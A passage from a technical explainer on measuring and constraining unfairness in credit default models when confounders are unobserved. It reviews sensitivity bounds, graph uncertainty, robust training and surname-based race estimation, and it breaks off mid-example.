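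Schröder and colleagues allow for three kinds of unobserved confounder, which they name after the effects they distort:

- A direct confounder affects the protected attribute and the outcome. Family money might help someone get a visa and also help them avoid default.
- An indirect confounder affects the protected attribute and a mediator. Race plays this role in the lending example.
- A spurious confounder affects the protected attribute and a recorded background variable. The region where people grew up might influence both their trade and their chance of emigrating.

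One parameter limits the confounding of the mediators, and another limits the confounding of the outcome. When the outcome is a score, no unrecorded variable directly affects it, so the bank has to choose only the parameter for the mediators.

The method also assumes that no unobserved confounder affects both a mediator and the outcome, or two mediators. This is hard to believe when the outcome is actual default, because family wealth can give an applicant a better credit history and also pay the instalments when the applicant is ill. The same kind of variable undermined Rajamanickam's estimate of direct discrimination in New York mortgages. When the outcome is a computed score, the first part of the assumption holds automatically, but family wealth might still affect two mediators, such as credit history and having a guarantor. A bank could probably avoid this problem by treating the whole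 file as one mediator and ordering files by their score.

Schröder and colleagues describe their bounds as sharp, meaning that no narrower range would be valid under the same assumptions. That claim is too strong for a computed score. With the example's figures, their formula puts the indirect effect between −12 and 22.5 points, whereas the calculation above gives 0 to 4.5. The results differ because the formula treats the average score of immigrant workers' actual files as uncertain, although the bank can compute it. For the same reason, the formula gives a range for the direct effect, which the bank can find exactly by rerunning the model. The wider ranges still contain the true effects, but a bank that used them as limits would hold its model to a stricter standard than the sensitivity model requires.

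Schröder and colleagues tested their bounds on simulated data with built-in confounding and known true effects. The bounds contained those effects whenever Γ was large enough, while the estimates that ignored confounding missed them. With real applicants, the true effects are unknown, so the choice of Γ has to rest on other evidence.

### Choosing Γ

*Sensitivity Analysis to Unobserved Confounding with Copula-based Normalizing Flows* (2025) reviews two ways analysts use sensitivity models. Some fix the strength of confounding and calculate the range of possible effects. Others find the strength that would explain an effect away, then debate whether any confounding that strong exists. Schröder and colleagues recommend the first approach when the bank has grounds for assuming a limit on the strength of confounding, and the second when it doesn't.

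Analysts usually justify a value of Γ by comparing the unobserved confounder with a recorded variable. Suppose the bank pools applicants from all trades, and immigrant workers make up 20% of all applicants but a third of those in construction. Working in construction then raises the odds of being an immigrant worker from 0.25 to 0.5, a factor of 2. If the bank thinks race is no more closely tied to immigrant status than construction work is, it can set Γ to 2. If it thinks the tie might be 50% stronger, it can set Γ to 3.

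This comparison makes an abstract number easier to discuss, but the recorded variables may be a poor guide to the missing one. Lenders collect information that helps them predict default and that the law lets them ask for. Race is missing because of the law, so we have no reason to expect its link with immigrant status to resemble that of a trade or a wage. The comparison can also go wrong in small groups. If a few applicants work as interpreters and nearly all of them are immigrants, the odds of being an immigrant in that trade are very high, and Γ has to cover every value of the confounder, however rare. Setting Γ to match the most extreme trade would make the range too wide to be useful, while matching a typical trade would leave some applicants outside the limit.

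When the bank knows which variable is missing, it may be able to use outside data. A census that reports how many people in each racial group are immigrant workers would give the odds directly. The bank would still have to assume that its applicants resemble the people in the census, which might not be true if one group has learned not to apply.

With a breakdown level, the bank does not have to choose Γ in advance. It increases Γ until the range reaches zero and reports that value, which is 2 in the example. For any smaller Γ, the range shows which group the model disadvantages. But someone still has to decide whether confounding of that strength is plausible. If race is the suspected confounder, 2 does not seem high, because immigrant workers often come from a handful of countries and their racial mix can easily differ from that of nationals by more than the example requires.

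The breakdown level also measures only how secure a finding of unfairness is, which is just part of what a regulator might need to know. A bank that wants to show its model is fair has to look at the other end of the range. Suppose the tolerance for the indirect effect, measured as in the first example, is 4 points. The estimate of 3 points is within the tolerance, but the upper end of the range exceeds it once Γ reaches about 1.19, which corresponds to a very weak confounder. The same data therefore provide moderate evidence that immigrant status matters but almost no evidence that its effect is tolerable.

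*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* tests whether an audit finding holds as the assumed confounding gets stronger. The audit had ruled a model non-compliant because its unfairness exceeded a tolerance of 0.05. The lower confidence limit on unfairness stayed above that tolerance at every confounding strength tested, from 0 to 1.5, and was still about 0.21 at 1.5. This supports the ruling, but the range tested is too narrow to show how much confounding would overturn it. On this scale 0 means no confounding, so a strength of 1.5 is not comparable with a Γ of 1.5.

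Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a popular shortcut, the E-value, in 2017. It starts from a risk ratio, RR, which compares how often something happens in two groups:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

Thin histories are twice as common among immigrant workers as among nationals, so the risk ratio is 2 and the E-value is about 3.4. A confounder that was 3.4 times as common among immigrant workers, and made a thin history 3.4 times as likely, could explain the whole difference. Rajamanickam's figure of 1.68 for mortgage denials has the same interpretation.

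The E-value is popular because it needs no data beyond the risk ratio, but this is also its main weakness. Two studies with the same ratio get the same E-value even if one controlled for dozens of plausible confounders and the other for none. The formula also assumes both links are equally strong. In the world described above, the racial group is only twice as common among immigrant workers, far short of the E-value of 3.4, but it accounts for the whole risk ratio because only its members have thin histories. Someone who reads the E-value as the minimum for each link separately will think the finding is more secure than it is.

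Values from different sensitivity models are not interchangeable either. Statistician Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares two people with the same recorded features and limits the ratio of their odds. In the same world those odds are 0.5 and 0.125, so Rosenbaum's parameter would be 4, whereas the marginal model's Γ is 2. A third family, the f-sensitivity models, limits an average distortion and is therefore less vulnerable to a few extreme cases. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) shows that one general formula covers all three models, each of which uses a different measure of how far the confounder's distribution in one group departs from its overall distribution. A shared formula makes it easier to run several analyses on the same data, but a lender would still need to choose and defend a number for each.

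Some methods limit the confounder's effect on the outcome as well. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) demonstrates one such method, by Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues, on simulated data modelled on a case at the travel company Booking.com. The method extends the omitted-variable formula, in which the bias is the product of two links, to estimates from machine-learning models, and the analyst sets a limit for each link. For a bank that has evidence about both links, this should give a narrower range than Γ alone. In the first example, a census and a ceiling on the effect of race together kept the effect of immigrant status on thin histories between 10 and 30 points. A bank with evidence about only one link would have to guess the other limit, so Γ would be the more defensible choice.

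### Correlated errors and counterfactual fairness

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues had already studied the related question of how unfair a model could become to individuals if its designer overlooked a link between two features.

Their main example is a model that predicts American law students' first-year grades from earlier grades and admission test scores. Race affects both features, and earlier grades also affect the test score. To satisfy counterfactual fairness, the analyst uses only the error of each feature as input, which is the part the causal model leaves unexplained.

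The errors, meaning the parts of the test scores that the model leaves unexplained, are independent of race only if the causal model is right. Suppose unrecorded family support raises both earlier grades and test scores. An analyst who doesn't know this will overestimate how much earlier grades affect test scores. The estimate of race's direct effect on test scores will also be wrong, and the errors will still carry information about race.

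Kilbertus and colleagues represent such a hidden link as a correlation, p, between the errors. The analyst calculates the resulting unfairness in four stages:

1. Fit the original causal model, with p = 0, and train the supposedly fair predictor on its errors.
2. Fit a second causal model with the same arrows but a chosen correlation p, and treat it as the truth.
3. Use the second model to work out the grades and test score each student would have had if their race had been different.
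4. Run these figures through the original model and predictor. The unfairness is the squared difference between this prediction and the student's actual one, averaged over all students.

If the original model were right, the two predictions would be identical. The analyst can repeat the calculation for different values of p to get a curve, which serves the same purpose as the table of ranges for Γ. The analyst can also start from an unacceptable level of unfairness and find the smallest correlation that would produce it.

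On the law-school data, the curve rises sharply as soon as p moves away from zero, climbs gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rises steeply again. Negative correlations cause less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first steep rise comes from a slight error in the form of the model and the second from numerical instability. If they are right, an analyst can learn little about confounding from the two steepest parts of the curve, and the gradual middle has no obvious point at which to call the model unsafe.

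With three or more features, the correlations need not all be at their maximum in the worst case, and some combinations are mathematically impossible. If one feature is equally correlated with two others that are uncorrelated with each other, that shared correlation cannot exceed about 0.71. With nine such mutually uncorrelated features, the limit falls to a third. Kilbertus and colleagues therefore search for the worst combination with an optimiser. They tested it on a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, predicting health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. The curve had much the same shape. The optimiser can return a combination that is only locally the worst, so the true maximum may be higher than the curve shows.

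In both datasets, two ordinary predictors, one using all the features and the other using all except race, looked more unfair than the counterfactually fair predictor at every level of confounding. This is encouraging for causal methods, but Kilbertus and colleagues measured unfairness differently for the two kinds of predictor. They measured how much the fair predictor's predictions change when a student's race changes, but how far the ordinary predictors' predictions differ from the fair one's. An ordinary predictor could differ a great deal from the fair one for reasons unrelated to race, such as greater accuracy.

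This method and that of Schröder and colleagues cover different gaps for a lender. Unlike Schröder and colleagues, Kilbertus and colleagues allow hidden links between features, such as family wealth affecting both a guarantor and a credit history. Their experiments don't include a hidden cause of the protected attribute, such as race in the immigrant-worker example. They also assume that each feature equals some function of its causes plus a bell-shaped error, which the odds limit doesn't require. That assumption may be tolerable for test scores, but it fits poorly with credit files, which are full of yes-or-no entries and counts of missed payments.

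A correlation is easier to explain to a non-specialist than an odds ratio because it always lies between −1 and 1, but it is no easier to judge whether a correlation of, say, 0.3 is realistic for a variable that no one has measured. The study of copula-based flows uses a similar parameter for the effect of an exposure on an outcome, with flexible neural networks in place of fixed equations.

### Bounds without a limit on confounding

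An analyst who can't justify any value of Γ can consider every causal model that fits the data. In the credit example, this gives a range of −4.2 to 10.8 points (last row of the table). The range doesn't depend on a guess about Γ, but it is of little use to a bank because it includes large effects in both directions.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, developed a version of this approach for the direct, indirect and spurious effects. They prove that when the recorded variables are categorical, a confounder with a limited number of values can reproduce any pattern in the data along with the effect of interest, so the search can be limited to such confounders. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. Their algorithm draws thousands of causal models that fit the data, calculates the effect in each, and reports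 the range that contains 95% of the results.

They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The ranges were widest for age. If the tool had treated defendants over 30 as younger people with the same criminal records, their chance of a high-risk score would have risen by between 3 and 45 percentage points. The spurious effect of age could be anywhere from −26 to 32 points. For sex, the indirect effect lay between −2 and 17 points.

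For race, the result looks much more precise, with a spurious effect of 23 to 28 points. Most of that precision comes from the causal graph. An algorithm that infers graphs from data, supplemented by the researchers' background knowledge, produced a graph with no direct or indirect path from race to the score. The direct, indirect and spurious effects must add up to the observed gap of 25.4 points, so the spurious effect had to equal the whole gap. If the graph had allowed race to affect criminal records, for instance through heavier policing, part of the gap could have been an indirect effect and the range would have been wider.

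The middle 95% of results also does not give the same guarantee as a bound under Γ, because it depends on the algorithm's starting assumption about which causal models are likely. Where the data cannot distinguish between models, that assumption determines how many of each kind the algorithm draws. An analyst who wants the worst case can use the lowest and highest results instead, as Rho and colleagues suggest.

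Other limits suit quantities that vary continuously. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, assumes that neither the outcome nor people's chance of receiving a given treatment changes too abruptly as the treatment changes. Zhang's bounds hold even for treatments that are rare or absent in the data, where limits on the odds stop working. This could help with loan terms, which Majumdar and colleagues treat as the lender's decisions, because a bank may want to know how borrowers would have fared with loan sizes it seldom offers. It doesn't help with a yes-or-no attribute such as immigrant status, and the analyst still has to supply two constants that can't be estimated from the data.

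Even with no unobserved confounders, a bank could generally find only a range for the number of individuals its model harms. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, study the share of people whom a treatment makes worse off through each path. In the credit example with Γ = 1, being an immigrant worker lowers the share of clean histories from 80% to 60%. That same average drop could mean that it spoils the histories of 20% of people and improves none, or that it spoils 40% and improves another 20%. Even a randomised experiment could not tell these cases apart, because each person's history can be observed either as an immigrant worker or as a non-immigrant worker, but not as both.

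Yan and colleagues also show that harm along separate paths can disappear from the total. If the direct path harms half the population and helps the other half, and the indirect path does the reverse, no one is worse off overall. Their bounds assume no unobserved confounding, so a lender with both problems would need a wider range than either method gives.

### When the graph is uncertain

Every range so far depends on the causal graph having the right arrows, even if some variables are missing. A bank may also be unsure of the arrows. For example, it may not know whether occupation is a confounder or a mediator.

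In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) audit a model against many causal graphs. They resample the data repeatedly, run an algorithm that infers graphs from each sample, and keep every graph that fits. The analyst can rule some out in advance, for instance by forbidding arrows into race. For each remaining graph, they change everyone's protected attribute, recalculate the features it affects, and count how many of the model's decisions switch.

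They also used COMPAS data, but trained their own models to predict reoffending without race as an input. They allowed race, age and sex to affect the other features but not the reverse, which left 352 graphs. When they changed white defendants to Black, a logistic regression switched 26.5% of its low-risk predictions to high-risk (24.5% to 29.1% across the graphs). A random forest, which combines many decision trees, switched 42.2%.

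These results are in tension with those of Rho and colleagues, whose graph implies that changing a defendant's race would not affect the COMPAS score at all. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other because they examine different predictions, but they use records from the same source and differ on whether race affects the features that such predictions rely on. Rho and colleagues allow unobserved confounders and attribute the racial gap to them, whereas the other study assumes there are none, so any association between race and a criminal record has to be a causal effect of race.

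A narrow range across graphs can therefore mislead, because the graphs the algorithm found may agree only because they share a false assumption. The analyst's own restrictions also matter, as a second experiment on American census data shows. With no restrictions, the audit produced no clear evidence that models predicting high incomes were unfair to women. Once Valério and colleagues forbade other features from affecting sex, it indicated unfairness with high confidence. Few would dispute that occupation does not affect sex, but many of the causal links between variables in a credit file are less obvious.

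*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) groups features into clusters, such as all the entries about education, and infers arrows only between clusters, so there are fewer arrows to determine. The inferred arrows may allow several sets of control variables, at least one of which is correct for the true graph. The method trains a model to limit its unfairness under the set that makes it greatest. It handles uncertain arrows as cautiously as Schröder and colleagues handle uncertain confounding, but it too assumes that no confounder is missing.

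In principle, the algorithm by Rho and colleagues handles both problems, because it can pool results from several graphs, each with its own unobserved confounders. In their COMPAS study, though, they used a single graph for each attribute. A bank unsure whether occupation is a confounder or a mediator could more simply use the odds limit to calculate a range under each assumption, then take the lowest and highest values across the two ranges.

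## Training a default model under worst-case fairness constraints

Once a bank can calculate the range of unfairness that an unobserved confounder allows, it can train a default model to keep the whole range within a tolerance. Schröder and colleagues presented a method for this at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They tested it on simulated data and on American prison sentences, but not on credit data, so their results are only indirect evidence of how much accuracy a lender's model would lose.

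### The training loop

Schröder and colleagues minimise the prediction error, or loss, of the model f under a condition for each of the three causal effects:

$$\min_f \ \text{loss}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max\{|\text{CF}^{+}|,\ |\text{CF}^{-}|\} \le \tau_{\text{CF}}, \qquad \text{CF} \in \{\text{DE}, \text{IE}, \text{SE}\}.$$

CF stands for the direct, indirect or spurious effect on the model's scores, and the plus and minus signs mark the upper and lower ends of its range. Using the larger absolute value limits unfairness in either direction. Each effect has its own tolerance, so a bank that considers a person's trade a legitimate basis for lending could allow a larger spurious effect.

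The method works like this:

1. From its past applicants, the bank fits a model of A given Z, such as the share of immigrant workers in each trade.
2. It fits a model of M given A and Z, such as the share of clean credit histories among immigrant workers in each trade.
3. It scores the past applicants with the current default model, calculates the upper and lower ends of each effect, and keeps the larger absolute value, c.
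4. It adds a penalty to the loss if c exceeds τ, and adjusts the default model to reduce the total.
5. After several adjustments it updates the penalty and returns to step 3. It stops when every c is within its tolerance and the loss is acceptably low.

The penalty comes from a standard technique called the augmented Lagrangian. While a model exceeds its tolerance, training minimises

$$\text{loss}(f) + \lambda\,(c-\tau) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,(c-\tau)^2.$$

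After each round, λ rises by μ(c − τ), and μ grows by a fixed factor. With the squared term alone, training would settle slightly above the tolerance τ, because the penalty almost vanishes there. The λ term continues to push c down near τ.

The published pseudocode instead updates λ by subtracting μc, so a more unfair model would face a smaller penalty in the next round. This looks like a printing error, since the textbook rule uses the difference between c and τ, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to correct it.

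The bank fits the models in steps 1 and 2 only once, because neither depends on f. The sensitivity model has to cover only the mediators, because the bank can compute the score for any combination of status, trade and credit history.

Step 2 is much harder with real credit files. Schröder and colleagues use a single mediator with a few possible values, and they say no existing method gives the narrowest possible range for continuous mediators without strong assumptions about their form. A bank would have to group wages, loan sizes and years of credit history into bands and then predict combinations of bands. The worst case also puts extra weight on the files with the highest scores. Which files score highest can change as training changes the model, so the bank would have to sort the files by score again in every round.

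A model that places applicants in risk grades needs more constraints. The bank could limit the three effects on the average grade, or limit them separately for each grade, which means 15 constraints for five grades.

### Credit histories with a tolerance of three points

In the earlier example, clean histories score 5% and thin ones 20%. At Γ = 2, immigrant status could lower the share of clean histories by as much as 46 points, so its effect on the average score could be 0.46 times the 15-point score difference, or 6.9 points. If the bank tolerates 3 points, the score difference can be at most

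$$\frac{0.03}{0.46} \approx 0.065.$$

A constraint that ignored confounding would leave the model as it was, because its estimated effect is exactly 3 points.

If the original scores match the true default rates and training minimises squared error, the best scores with a 6.5-point difference are 7.0% for clean histories and 13.6% for thin ones, which keeps the average at 8.6%. When λ starts at 0 and μ starts at 1 and grows by 50% each round, the score difference falls from 15 points to 11.9, then 9.4, 7.8, 6.9, 6.6 and 6.5. The table gives the result for other values of Γ.

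| Γ | Largest permitted score difference, points | Score, clean history | Score, thin history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 5.5 | 7.3% | 12.8% |
| No limit | 4.2 | 7.6% | 11.8% |

Most of the change happens at low values of Γ. Allowing for weak confounding (Γ = 1.5) removes 7 points of the difference, and dropping the limit on confounding removes fewer than 4 more. A bank that can't decide between Γ = 2 and Γ = 3 would lose little by choosing 3. Even with no limit, the model can still make some use of credit history.

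The constraint helps people with thin histories, two-thirds of whom are nationals in this example, rather than immigrant workers as a group. The 60% of immigrant workers with clean histories get a worse score than before, though their actual default rate is still 5%.

### Scores and approvals

The constraint applies to average scores, but many lenders use scores only to approve or reject. If the bank rejects everyone scored above 10%, it turns away all applicants with thin histories under both the original and constrained models. These applicants make up 40% of immigrant workers and 20% of nationals. The constrained model therefore satisfies the 3-point tolerance without changing anyone's outcome. With a cutoff of 15%, the bank would approve everyone under the constrained model until it noticed the extra defaults and lowered the cutoff.

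This problem extends beyond the example. If a bank moves every score halfway towards the average, it halves all three effects and their ranges but keeps applicants in the same order. It can therefore meet any tolerance above zero by compressing its scores enough, then move its cutoff to approve exactly the same people. Schröder and colleagues do not discuss this loophole, but it follows from their definition of the effects as differences between averages.

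A lender that uses a cutoff should therefore constrain the approval decision, which is far more demanding than constraining the score. At Γ = 2, rejecting every thin file could create an effect of 46 points on the approval rate. To keep that effect within 3 points while approving all clean files, the bank could reject only about 6.5% of thin files. Constraining the score makes more sense for a lender that sets interest rates by risk, because smaller differences in scores mean smaller differences in rates.

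### With and without the protected attribute as an input

American lenders may not use race as an input, and some banks would choose to leave out immigrant status. The training method still works without these inputs if the bank knows the protected attribute of past applicants, which it needs for steps 1 and 2.

If the model does not use the protected attribute as an input, the direct effect is exactly zero and the bank can drop that constraint. The published formulas give bounds that are too wide for a computed score. For the model that uses only credit history, they would still put the direct effect anywhere between −12 and 18 points at Γ = 2. A bank that trained with these bounds would reduce the differences between applicants' scores to prevent direct discrimination that cannot occur.

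The formula for the indirect effect is also too strict. Suppose the bank wants to limit this effect to 3 points among immigrant workers. If it uses their actual files, scores for clean and thin histories can differ by up to 10 points. Under the published formula, the scores can differ by only 2 points, at about 8.1% and 10.1%, so credit history would barely affect them.

Including the attribute can instead hide unequal treatment of people with the same history. Suppose a model scores every national at 8%, and immigrant workers at 5% if their history is clean and 12.5% if it is thin, so that immigrant workers also average 8%. The indirect and spurious effects, as defined earlier, depend only on the scores people would get as nationals. Those are all 8%, so both effects are zero however strong the confounding. The direct effect is also zero because it compares averages. Yet an immigrant worker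 with a thin history scores 4.5 percentage points worse than a national with the same history.

Schröder and colleagues argue that when an attribute has two values, constraining the effects in one direction is enough, by symmetry. The example shows that this is wrong for a model that uses the attribute. A bank could add the same constraints with the groups swapped, which would limit how strongly the model penalises immigrant workers for thin histories. Leaving immigrant status out of the model is a simpler fix, because people with identical files then get identical scores.

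### Results on simulated data

For their main tests, Schröder and colleagues simulated datasets of 20,000 people, each with a protected attribute, a background variable, a mediator and an outcome, all binary. One setting has a direct confounder, which affects the outcome, and the other has an indirect confounder, which affects the mediator. They varied the "confounding level" from 1 to 4.

Three neural networks with the same design were trained on each dataset: a standard model with no fairness constraint, a naive fair model with constraints that ignored confounding, and a robust model with constraints on the worst case. The tolerance was 2 percentage points. The table gives the ranges of the effects, in percentage points, for a direct confounder at level 2, averaged over five runs.

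| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 to 14 | −25 to −14 | −2 to 1 |
| Naive fair | 5 to 6 | −4 to −2 | 0 |
| Robust | 0 to 1 | −2 to −1 | 0 |

The robust model's ranges stay within the tolerance when averaged across runs, but some individual runs may have exceeded it, because the ends of the direct and indirect ranges had standard deviations of 1 to 2 points between runs.

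The robust model was also the least accurate at every level. The next table gives each model's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Confounder and level | Standard | Naive fair | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Direct, 2 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Direct, 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
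| Direct, 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Indirect, 1 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Indirect, 2 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Indirect, 3 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Indirect, 4 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With a direct confounder at level 3, the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.52, so the robust model ranks people barely better than chance and no lender could use it.

The constraint doesn't require that loss, however, because compressing the standard model's scores would have met the tolerance and kept the AUC at 0.80. The robust model also does much better at level 2 than at level 1 or 3, and this lack of a clear pattern suggests that unstable training caused part of the loss. The overly wide ranges from the published formulas may also have contributed.

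The simulated data are also a hard case because the protected attribute strongly affects the outcome, both directly and through the mediator, so a fair model has to give up much of what predicts the outcome. In real credit data, missed payments and debt levels vary widely within each group, immigrant workers and nationals. A lender might therefore lose less accuracy, but these experiments don't measure how much less.

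### How much confounding the simulations contain

The name "confounding level" is misleading. Schröder and colleagues draw the unobserved confounder from a normal distribution whose mean is the level and whose variance is always $e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. Raising the level therefore moves everyone's value up by the same amount without increasing the differences between people, which are the only thing that can confound a comparison.

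Those differences are tiny, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. In the simulation's equations, each additional unit of the confounder divides the odds of having the protected attribute by e, so for 95% of the simulated people the confounder changes those odds by a factor of no more than about 1.3, whatever the level.

The omitted-variable formula gives the resulting bias. Among people with the same background, those with and without the attribute differ by only about 0.018 in their average value of the confounder. One unit of a direct confounder changes the probability of the outcome by at most about 25 percentage points, so the bias in the direct effect is less than half a percentage point, well below the tolerance of 2 points.

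Raising the level also makes the protected attribute rarer, from about 62% of people at level 1 to 38% at level 4, and in the direct setting it makes the outcome rarer too. Schröder and colleagues report that estimates which ignore confounding miss the true effects, but if they ran the simulation as published, a confounder this weak could not cause a large error. The experiments are therefore more informative about the downsides of guarding against confounding than about how well the method handles it.

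The comparison with the naive fair model also has a weakness, because that model did not meet its own constraint. Training was supposed to keep its direct effect within 2 points, but the effect ranged from 5 to 6 points. The range for any Γ includes the estimate for Γ = 1, which assumes no confounding, so the direct effect was on average at least 5 points even without confounding. The naive model's AUC at level 3 was also almost identical to the standard model's. Part of the robust model's advantage may therefore come from the naive model's failure to meet its constraint.

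### A utility score that doesn't match the effects

Schröder and colleagues also combine accuracy and fairness in a single figure, the fairness utility:

$$\text{utility} = 0.75 \times \text{AUC} - 0.25 \times F,$$

where F is the average of the three worst-case effects. With a direct confounder at level 2, they report −0.74 for the standard model, −0.81 for the naive fair model and −0.47 for the robust model, which makes the robust model look best.

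These figures conflict with the ranges reported for the same setting. Solving the formula for F gives 5.4, 5.6 and 4.2, but F is an effect on a probability and can't exceed 1. The ranges in the table above give F values of about 0.14, 0.03 and 0.01. With those values, the utilities become 0.584, 0.583 and 0.569, and the robust model comes last by a small margin.

Schröder and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The published utilities may use a much larger Γ, which could make the loose formulas give values above 1, or they may contain a mistake. The recalculated ranking also depends on giving accuracy three times the weight of fairness, so it doesn't prove that the robust model is worse. But the published utilities are poor evidence that the robust model's gain in fairness outweighs its loss of accuracy.

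The same discrepancy appears in a further simulation with four continuous background variables. The published utilities imply an F between 2.2 and 2.6 for the robust model, although Schröder and colleagues report that every effect stayed below the tolerance of 0.5. Even a tolerance of 0.5 would allow a gap of 50 percentage points, which is far too much for a lender. The robust model's AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 and was higher than the naive fair model's at three of the four levels. A stricter constraint shouldn't normally improve predictions, so chance differences in training may have mattered about as much as the constraint.

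### Prison sentences

The only real data come from a 2016 US government survey of prison inmates. Schröder and colleagues predicted the length of drug offenders' sentences, up to one year. The protected attribute was whether the offender was white, and the mediator was the record of earlier court verdicts. They trained the robust model with Γ = 2 and a tolerance of zero.

The standard model predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders than for white ones, while the robust model predicted similar lengths for both. This confirms that the constraint changes predictions in the intended direction, but not that the ranges contain the true effects, which are unknown.

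Schröder and colleagues describe the increase in prediction error as very small when Γ rises from 1 to 4, compared with a model that already has a fairness constraint. Their table of model settings appears to give a mean squared error of 3.24 for the standard model and 4.96 for the robust one, a 53% increase. If so, most of that increase came from the fairness constraint itself, and little came from the protection against confounding.

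That second finding may not carry over to lending, because of the zero tolerance. The range for the indirect effect can shrink to exactly zero only if the score doesn't respond to the mediator at all. This is true at both Γ = 1.5 and Γ = 4, so if every model had a tolerance of zero, raising Γ further didn't tighten the constraint. A bank that wants its model to use credit history needs a positive tolerance, and the choice of Γ then affects the scores, as in the credit-history example.

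### Other robust methods

Schröder and colleagues cite two earlier methods that aim to keep a model fair even if some assumptions about the causal model are wrong. A 2019 method by Yongkai Wu and others deals with counterfactual fairness when it can't be determined from the data, and a 2021 method by Yoichi Chikahara and others limits effects along particular causal paths for individuals. According to Schröder and colleagues, neither trains a model to limit direct, indirect and spurious effects under unobserved confounding.

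The main practical difference is whether a method requires choosing and justifying a value for Γ, the limit on confounding. A method that allows for any confounding consistent with the data doesn't, but it may have to restrict the model more. In the credit-history example, removing the limit lowers the permitted score difference from 6.5 points to 4.2. This reduction is modest, but it could be much larger with other data.

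Lenders that use simpler fairness measures also depend on good data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) tests parity metrics, which compare rates between groups, with three kinds of classifier on 14 standard fairness datasets. It finds that even minor biases in the data could greatly change the fairness assessments. A lender that trains its model to equalise approval rates should therefore check how much its result depends on the quality of its records.

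### Choosing decisions that hold up under confounding

Policy learning, a related field, uses past data to choose a decision rule, such as which borrowers a lender should give a longer repayment period. Past loan officers may have offered longer periods to people who impressed them in ways they never recorded, so simply comparing the repayment rates of borrowers with longer and shorter periods would be misleading.

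Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou applied the limit on the odds to this problem. Their method looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result across all confounders the limit allows. In the lending example, Γ would limit how strongly the loan officers' unrecorded impressions affected the repayment period, whereas Schröder and colleagues use it to limit the link between a confounder and immigrant status.

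Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, identify several weaknesses in that method. Its loose bound on the benefit of a rule makes its recommendations too cautious, it cannot use many popular machine-learning models to estimate who received the treatment in the past, and it requires slow, repeated optimisation. They derive an exact formula for the worst case and use it to score each person in the data. Standard software can then find the rule with the highest total score. The rule can be a short decision tree, which a lender would find easier to explain to a regulator than a neural network.

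Allowing for confounding can change the recommended rule considerably. In data from an American job-training programme, Jin and colleagues found the usual method recommended training for nearly everyone. As they allowed for stronger confounding, their method increasingly favoured people with more education and lower past earnings. In data from Head Start, a preschool programme for poor families, the usual method would have enrolled no children, while the robust one prioritised those with lower family incomes and less-educated mothers.

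These examples show that caution doesn't always mean doing less, but they don't show that the robust rules work better in practice. The robust method guarantees a minimum benefit only if the actual confounding stays within the chosen limit.

The job-training study also offers a way to choose that limit. It assigned eligibility for training at random, so Jin and colleagues had a separate, experimental range for the programme's benefit. They raised the sensitivity parameter until the lower end of their own range was no higher than the lower end of the experimental range. A bank could do something similar by offering randomly chosen borrowers a longer repayment period. But it can't assign immigrant status at random, so such an experiment wouldn't help it choose Γ for a fairness constraint.

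Robust policy learning protects the decision-maker's objective, such as repayment or profit, but doesn't make the rule fair to each group. Jin and colleagues restrict the choice to rules that meet a fairness requirement, but the requirement could still rest on a confounded estimate. In principle, a bank could combine the two approaches by choosing the rule with the best worst-case profit among those whose worst-case unfairness is within its tolerance. It would need separate parameters for confounding of the protected attribute and confounding of past loan decisions, with separate evidence for each.

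## Fairness constraints when applicants' race is unrecorded

To train a model under a worst-case constraint, a bank has to know which past borrowers belonged to the protected group. Most American lenders outside the mortgage market don't know their borrowers' race, because the law generally stops them from asking. They can estimate race from other data, but errors in those estimates can lead them to misjudge whether a model is fair.

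American default models can't use race as an input, so the whole gap in average scores between Black and white applicants comes from indirect and spurious effects. A lender has to find out how large the gap is before it can work out how much of it comes from each.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in the late 2000s. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains how the agency used it to examine lenders:

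1. Look up the applicant's surname on a Census Bureau list of 151,671 surnames. The list gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each of six racial and ethnic groups. For example, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white.
2. Find the small census area that contains the applicant's address.
3. For each group, calculate the share of its adult members nationwide who live in that area.
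4. For each group, multiply the surname share by the area share. Divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In symbols, if $n_r$ is the surname share for group r and $h_r$ is its area share, the probability that the applicant belongs to group r is

$$\frac{n_r h_r}{\sum_k n_k h_k}.$$

Take an applicant named Smith, and suppose for simplicity that the other 27% of Smiths are all Black. The applicant's area is home to 4 in every 100,000 of the country's Black adults and 1 in every 100,000 of its white adults. The probability that the applicant is Black is

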